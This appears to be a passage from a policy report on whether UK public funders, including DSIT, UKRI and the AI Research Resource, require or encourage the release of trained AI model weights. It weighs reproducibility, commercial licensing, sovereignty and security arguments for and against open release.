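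It is unclear whether Cosine will release the weights. The government did not mention a requirement to do so when it announced the award, and Cosine has business reasons not to. Publishing the weights would let competitors offer the same model and would give foreign governments a system intended for sensitive British work. Cosine's platform can run entirely inside a customer's own systems, cut off from the internet, so a bank or defence contractor might hold a copy under contract while academic researchers had no access. Bristol's April 2026 terms are poorly suited to this project, unless Cosine's award came with different conditions.

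### Security and AISI's grant terms

The security argument against open release starts with the loss of control over the model. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block some requests and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

AISI has found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, the safeguards on a leading closed model delay attackers by only a few months, until they can download an open model that is about as capable. This strengthens the case for testing the most powerful open models before release, as the government suggested in 2024, and for fixing vulnerable systems quickly.

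AISI's finding concerns the most capable open-weight models, so it is much less relevant to a typical university model. Many academic projects build something small or specialised, such as FinText's financial forecasting models. A university language model weaker than those already available for download would give an attacker little new. For such a model, the finding, if anything, weakens the security objection to release.

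Comparisons of general-purpose models would not show how dangerous some specialised models are. A team might, for example, train a leading open-weight model further to find flaws in software, or build a biological model with hazardous uses. The government recognised in its 2024 response that highly capable narrow systems might need different treatment if they had dangerous capabilities. A university would have to assess such a model individually, and might publish the paper but withhold the weights.

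AISI also pays for outside research through the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend. DSIT's *The Alignment Project*, the standard grant agreement for projects that the department funds, gives the recipient ownership of everything it produces. This covers any "database, design, document, technology, information, know how, system or process", which is broad enough to include code and model weights.

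In return the government gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use this material to support other projects. The licence lets it reproduce, publish, sub-license and sell the material. Officials could therefore share a grant-funded model to support other work if they had a copy, but the intellectual property clauses do not require either side to release it.

The agreement defines "Publication" as announcements and publicity material about the project or the department, so the term has little to do with scientific papers. The publicity clauses require recipients to acknowledge the department's support but not to publish findings. DSIT makes the grant on the basis that the work is "research-based and non-commercial", but does not require the results to be free, as Bristol's contract does.

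Another clause might give the government some control over release. Recipients need written consent before they sell, transfer or change the use of an asset acquired or improved with the grant, and the agreement defines assets to include things "developed using the Grant". The clause seems intended for equipment. If it also covers trained models, giving one to a company would probably need permission, but it is less clear whether posting a copy online would count as a transfer.

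### Dependence on foreign AI

In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that British scientists could lose access to important AI, space and quantum technologies "at a whim". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported that the MPs cited recent US restrictions and wanted an "over-arching plan". The committee urged ministers to explain how the UK would become less dependent on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems. It is unclear whether the government has replied.

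People on both sides of the argument about release can cite this warning. Barber proposes to reduce dependence through open-source models, which any British university or hospital could keep running whatever a foreign supplier decided. Cosine's co-founder Yang Li, welcoming the company's AIRR award, spoke of sectors where "capability, security and national control cannot be outsourced", and he favours a British company with a model trained on British machines.

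An open model better protects a researcher who fears losing access, because nobody can withdraw a copy the university already holds, even if the developer is foreign. A private British supplier could raise its prices, close or be sold to an overseas buyer. A defence ministry may care more about keeping the model from other countries, which open release makes impossible. Ministers have used "sovereign" mainly to mean British ownership and control, and have funded both approaches without saying when one should take priority over the other.

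### Release as a condition of support

None of these statements makes release a general condition of public money or computing time. The Builder Fund comes closest, because teams had to be building open-source tools to qualify, but it covers at most 16 projects. SOFAIR's purpose is open-source AI, which sets a strong expectation for one laboratory but imposes nothing on other EPSRC grant holders. Bristol's April 2026 terms contained a much wider duty to make "all results" freely available, but ministers did not mention it when they announced that month's awards to start-ups.

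## UKRI's 2026 data policy and the views of the Turing Institute and academics

UKRI sets the terms of its own grants, so it could require researchers to release their models without waiting for ministers. It had an obvious opportunity to do so when it rewrote its research data policy, which it published on 14 October 2026. The policy's summary lists "models" among the outputs that researchers should manage and share responsibly, while EPSRC's 2011 framework does not mention models. But UKRI's descriptions of the new policy suggest that it encourages researchers to share models, and they do not announce a duty to do so.

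The policy covers research funded by the seven research councils and UKRI-wide schemes, and some research funded by Innovate UK and Research England. It applies to new funding opportunities from 1 April 2027, which leaves out some of the largest current AI awards. The SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories, for example, will presumably stay under the older rules unless their award terms specify otherwise.

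### What the policy means by open

UKRI wants research data to be "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". The equivalent objective in the April 2025 draft included only "as open as possible". The addition probably doesn't reflect a weaker commitment to openness, because UKRI's general guidance page, *Open research*, already used the full phrase in August 2026.

The policy also asks for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). FAIR data need not be open to everyone. A hospital dataset can meet the standard if researchers can find a description of it, learn who may use it and apply for access. A university could treat a model the same way by listing it in a public catalogue and giving the weights only to approved applicants.

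### Whether trained models are covered

*UK Research and Innovation research data policy*, the summary page for the new rules, lists the "research relevant digital objects" as algorithms, code, metadata, models, software and other supporting documentation. It does not specify whether "models" includes trained AI models. In the draft, UKRI seems to have used the word in its older scientific sense, as in a climate model or a model of a bridge, defining models as "digital representations of real or intended physical objects, processes or systems".

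A neural network that predicts how proteins fold fits that definition fairly well, since it represents a physical process. A language model fits less well, though one could call it a representation of how people write. The draft's other categories might also apply, and the choice matters because the draft imposed duties on data that it did not yet impose on anything else.

| Category in the April 2025 draft | Would model weights fit? | Duty to share in the draft |
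|---|---|---|
| Research data: factual records needed to validate findings | Arguably, as numerical records produced by the research | Compulsory, with exceptions |
| Models: digital representations of objects, processes or systems | Probably for scientific models, less clearly for language models | None yet |
| Software: source code, and the files and libraries produced from it | Doubtful, because training produces weights from data as well as code | None yet |
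| Workflows: the exact steps used to generate results | No, but the training recipe would | None yet |

The draft named algorithms, software, code and workflows in its section on scope and added models only in its definitions. UKRI had not yet written the requirements for any of these and planned to develop them during 2025. The draft used "should" for good practice that was not compulsory and "must" for requirements. Failing to meet a requirement without a reason acceptable to UKRI would breach the policy.

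UKRI has described the final version in softer terms. It has said that the policy contains "high-level expectations" for software and other digital objects, and UKRI (2026) announced that it "promotes good practice" for sharing outputs such as research software. In a notice reposted in UKSP's *UKRI Research Data Policy* (2026), on the website of the UK's solar physics community, UKRI said that the policy clarifies existing expectations "without introducing significant new requirements". Compulsory release of model weights would be a significant new requirement for most AI teams, so a policy described this way is unlikely to include it.

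These descriptions do not settle whether the policy covers models. A grant holder needs the wording of the policy's section on what to share and its annex of definitions, particularly to see whether any "must" applies to models. The announcement refers to AI only in connection with strategies for dealing with AI-generated data and the use of AI, not the release of models.

Under the draft, classifying weights as data would have required teams to share the weights behind a published result by the day of publication, in a suitable repository, with a licence and a permanent identifier. Teams would have had to keep them accessible for at least ten years after publication or the last known reuse, whichever was later. Data not reported elsewhere would have been due within two years of the end of the funding.

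UKRI's draft allowed researchers to delete data after a proper assessment that considered the environmental impact of storage and the expense of producing the data again. A large training run can leave hundreds of intermediate copies of a model. A team could reasonably delete most of these, but would have good reason to keep the final weights because retraining is expensive.

### Grounds for keeping results closed

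The draft recognised legal, ethical, security and contractual reasons for restricting data. Its ethical examples included the locations of protected species and research with "dual use potential", meaning work that could be used for harm as well as good. Universities also had to carry out due diligence before sharing data openly. A team that fine-tuned a model to find software flaws would have had good grounds for withholding the model.

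UKRI also allowed researchers to delay or restrict sharing to manage intellectual property, provided that they kept the delay or restriction to a minimum. It accepted that a company's data might have to stay private in a joint project. For the university team that hopes to license its language model, these terms are a little stricter than the open access policy, which only requires the team to explain the restriction. The draft would have let UKRI ask why the team could not release the model after filing a patent, or why it could not let other academics test the model under an agreement.

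Researchers who restricted access to their data still had to give their reasons in the funding proposal and the paper, consider more limited forms of access and, where permitted, publish a description of the dataset. Such descriptions would be useful for AI even if every model stayed closed, because outsiders would know which models public money had paid for.

The draft would probably not have covered projects whose only public support was computing time. UKRI excluded people who used its research facilities without UKRI funding, though it noted that the facility's own data policy might apply. Isambard-AI belongs to a university, so the exclusion does not fit it exactly, and an award of AIRR time could arguably count as UKRI funding. If the final policy follows the draft on this point, a company with AIRR time but no grant would be bound only by the terms of its award and the computer's terms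 of use.

### What the consultation changed

UKRI received 105 written responses to the draft, and about 160 people attended its roundtables and workshops. They included researchers, universities, professional bodies and organisations that store data. Respondents broadly supported replacing the councils' separate policies with a single one. They mainly asked for clearer definitions, practical examples and help with the long-term cost of storing data.

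Respondents gave views on how the policy should treat software, one of the subjects UKRI had left open. They also wanted clearer rules for sensitive data and advice on applying them. In response, UKRI added its expectations for digital objects to the final text and published separate guidance on data about people. In October 2026 it reported the feedback only by theme and promised a detailed summary, so it is unclear how many respondents, if any, asked UKRI to make releasing code or models compulsory.

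UKRI is also paying the Institute of Research Software to develop a guide to good practice. It has promised advice on costing data management and a framework for monitoring the policy, both before April 2027. It has also promised guidance on how its expectations for intellectual property and open research "can be practised together", but gave no date. This guidance may matter most to AI teams. For now, universities have to reconcile the two themselves, as their technology transfer offices look for models to license while their libraries ask researchers to deposit them.

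### Data management plans

The policy's firmest new demand concerns data management plans, which set out what data a project will create and how the team will look after and share them. Salmon (2026) reported in *A shifting landscape of data management plans* that, under the final policy, applicants will normally submit an outline plan, with a full plan due within six months of the start of the award. For some data-intensive funding opportunities, the full plan may be required and assessed at the application stage.

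This goes further than the independent review UKRI commissioned from the consultancy Research Consulting. The reviewers proposed the six-month deadline only for highly complex projects and those using UKRI's own data repositories, and would have left most other projects to manage their plans with their universities. They also wanted every team to reflect on its data management at the end of the grant.

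An AI team could sensibly use a plan to say whether it intends to release its weights and to budget for storing them. The review gives reasons to doubt that this would change much. The consultants spoke to 71 people from funders, universities, publishers and other organisations, who did not think applicants ever lost a grant because of a weak plan. Peer reviewers often felt unqualified to judge the parts on intellectual property and sensitive data, which would decide whether a model stays closed. Salmon also reports that researchers leave visible data costs out of their bids for fear of looking expensive, and that some institutions have less than one full-time person to help them.

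### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, contains groups with different interests in openness. In *Delivering the UK's AI Future*, published in November 2026, its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which works on national security, called for a medium-sized British open-weight model.

More universities and hospitals could benefit from a medium-sized model, because many could run it on their own machines, while few have the hardware for the largest models. But the proposal is for the country to build one open model, and it would not oblige other grant holders to release theirs. It also comes from one centre and does not commit the institute as a whole.

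The institute's longest-running work on openness is *The Turing Way*, a free online handbook on reproducible and ethical data science. The institute started it in 2019, and a large community of volunteers now helps to write it. The handbook encourages researchers to share code and data so that others can repeat their work, but following this advice is voluntary and researchers don't lose grants for ignoring it.

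Other Turing researchers have worked on data that nobody can publish. In *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, Arenas and colleagues (2019) sorted projects into five tiers of sensitivity, each with its own rules on who can use the data, on what devices, and how results may leave the system. The FRIDGE project is now working on the secure use of sensitive data on AIRR, which would let researchers train models on material such as health records.

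Better access to sensitive data could make models harder to release. A trained model can retain details of individual people in its training data, and someone with the weights has more ways to extract them. In the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), a largely British group, warned that trusted research environments, the secure systems in which approved researchers analyse confidential records, lacked mature controls for this risk when trained models leave them. Checking a table of averages for identifiable patients is fairly routine, but a model with several billion weights is much harder to inspect. A team facing this risk might publish its code and let other approved researchers test the model inside the secure system.

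### Checking a paper without its model

The scientific case for releasing code is older than modern AI. In *The case for open computer programs* (2012), Darrel Ince of the Open University, Leslie Hatton of Kingston University and the programmer John Graham-Cumming argued that, with some exceptions, scientists should release the source code behind any result that depends on computation. They pointed out that a description in ordinary language is ambiguous, and two competent programmers can turn it into programs that give different answers. If a second team then fails to reproduce the result, nobody can tell whether the original finding or the new program was wrong.

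The argument is stronger for a trained model, because retraining is expensive and rarely produces the same model. If a paper reports that a model diagnoses a disease with 90% accuracy, the direct way to check is to run that model on new patients.

As an alternative to releasing copies of a model, Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, proposed in *Structured access* (2022) that the developer keep the system and let others use it, typically over the internet. Outsiders could test the diagnostic model on their own cases, which would be enough to check an accuracy figure, while the developer blocked misuse and prevented anyone from altering the model.

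It would not be enough for every kind of check. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, who both work on AI governance in Oxford, interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They found that insufficient access often limited safety research and that the access needed varied greatly between projects. Someone studying why a model makes a certain error may have to look at its internal calculations or retrain part of it. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended research interfaces that offer more access than the public version.

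Such interfaces suit large companies better than universities. A university team would have to keep a server running and vet applicants for years after the grant ended, and the researcher who understood the system might have left by then. Putting the weights in a repository costs much less. For an ordinary academic model with no serious security or privacy problem, the case for depositing the weights seems stronger, at least when the paper's main claim is about how that model performs.

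### Public return and commercial use

The other common argument for release is that taxpayers should benefit from what they have paid for. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments fund much of the risky early work behind new technologies while private companies take most of the rewards. A university that licenses a publicly funded model to a single firm could repeat that pattern.

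Mazzucato's argument also supports remedies other than open release. One she discusses is for the state to take a share of the profits, for example by holding equity, which resembles what Sovereign AI hopes to do with its right to invest. A profitable company could return money to the public without publishing anything. But most start-ups fail, and the public may then be left without either a profit or a model.

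University commercialisation staff reasonably object to automatic release. Turning a research model into a medical product can take years of trials and regulatory work, and an investor may refuse to pay for this if a rival can download the same weights on the first day. The public would then have a free model that no hospital could use. This objection is strongest when the weights are the company's main product, and weaker when customers are paying for regulatory approval, private data or technical support, which a rival cannot download.

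Licences allow some compromises between open release and commercial sale. Google DeepMind withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, a later version of its protein model, when it published the work in May 2024. Many scientists objected that they could not check or build on it. Six months later the company released the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics on request. A university could do the same and still sell commercial licences, but this would exclude small British firms that didn't pay, and they might also claim a share of the public return.

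### When a model is too dangerous to release

Supporters of openness do not generally argue that researchers should publish every model. Eiras and colleagues (2024), including Jakob Foerster and Philip Torr of Oxford, argued for responsible open release in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They compared the openness of 40 language models and weighed the benefits and risks of open models against those of closed ones. Their conclusion covers the near and medium term, so the answer could differ if capabilities change dramatically. Foerster's BOLD laboratory will have to decide whether to release its own systems openly.

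Those who favour restrictions doubt that openness will keep helping defenders as much as attackers. In computer security, publishing a flaw often makes everyone safer because the software's maker can fix it. Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the same cannot be assumed for AI. There may be no quick repair for a weakness in human biology or in people's ability to recognise a convincing lie. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some very capable systems the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits. They also examined other ways to get those benefits, including staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for problems.

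The best reply is that withholding one model achieves little when people can already download a similar one. AISI's comparison of open and closed models supports this for most university work. The reply does not apply to a model that can do something no public model can. The two groups may not disagree much on such cases, since both would want to know what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has.

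They differ more over who should have the burden of proof. Advocates of openness would normally release a model unless someone identifies a specific danger, while Seger and colleagues want developers of highly capable systems to assess the risks first. A university laboratory may lack the staff to test for biological or cyber misuse. To require release by default, UKRI would need to decide who does that testing and who pays for it.
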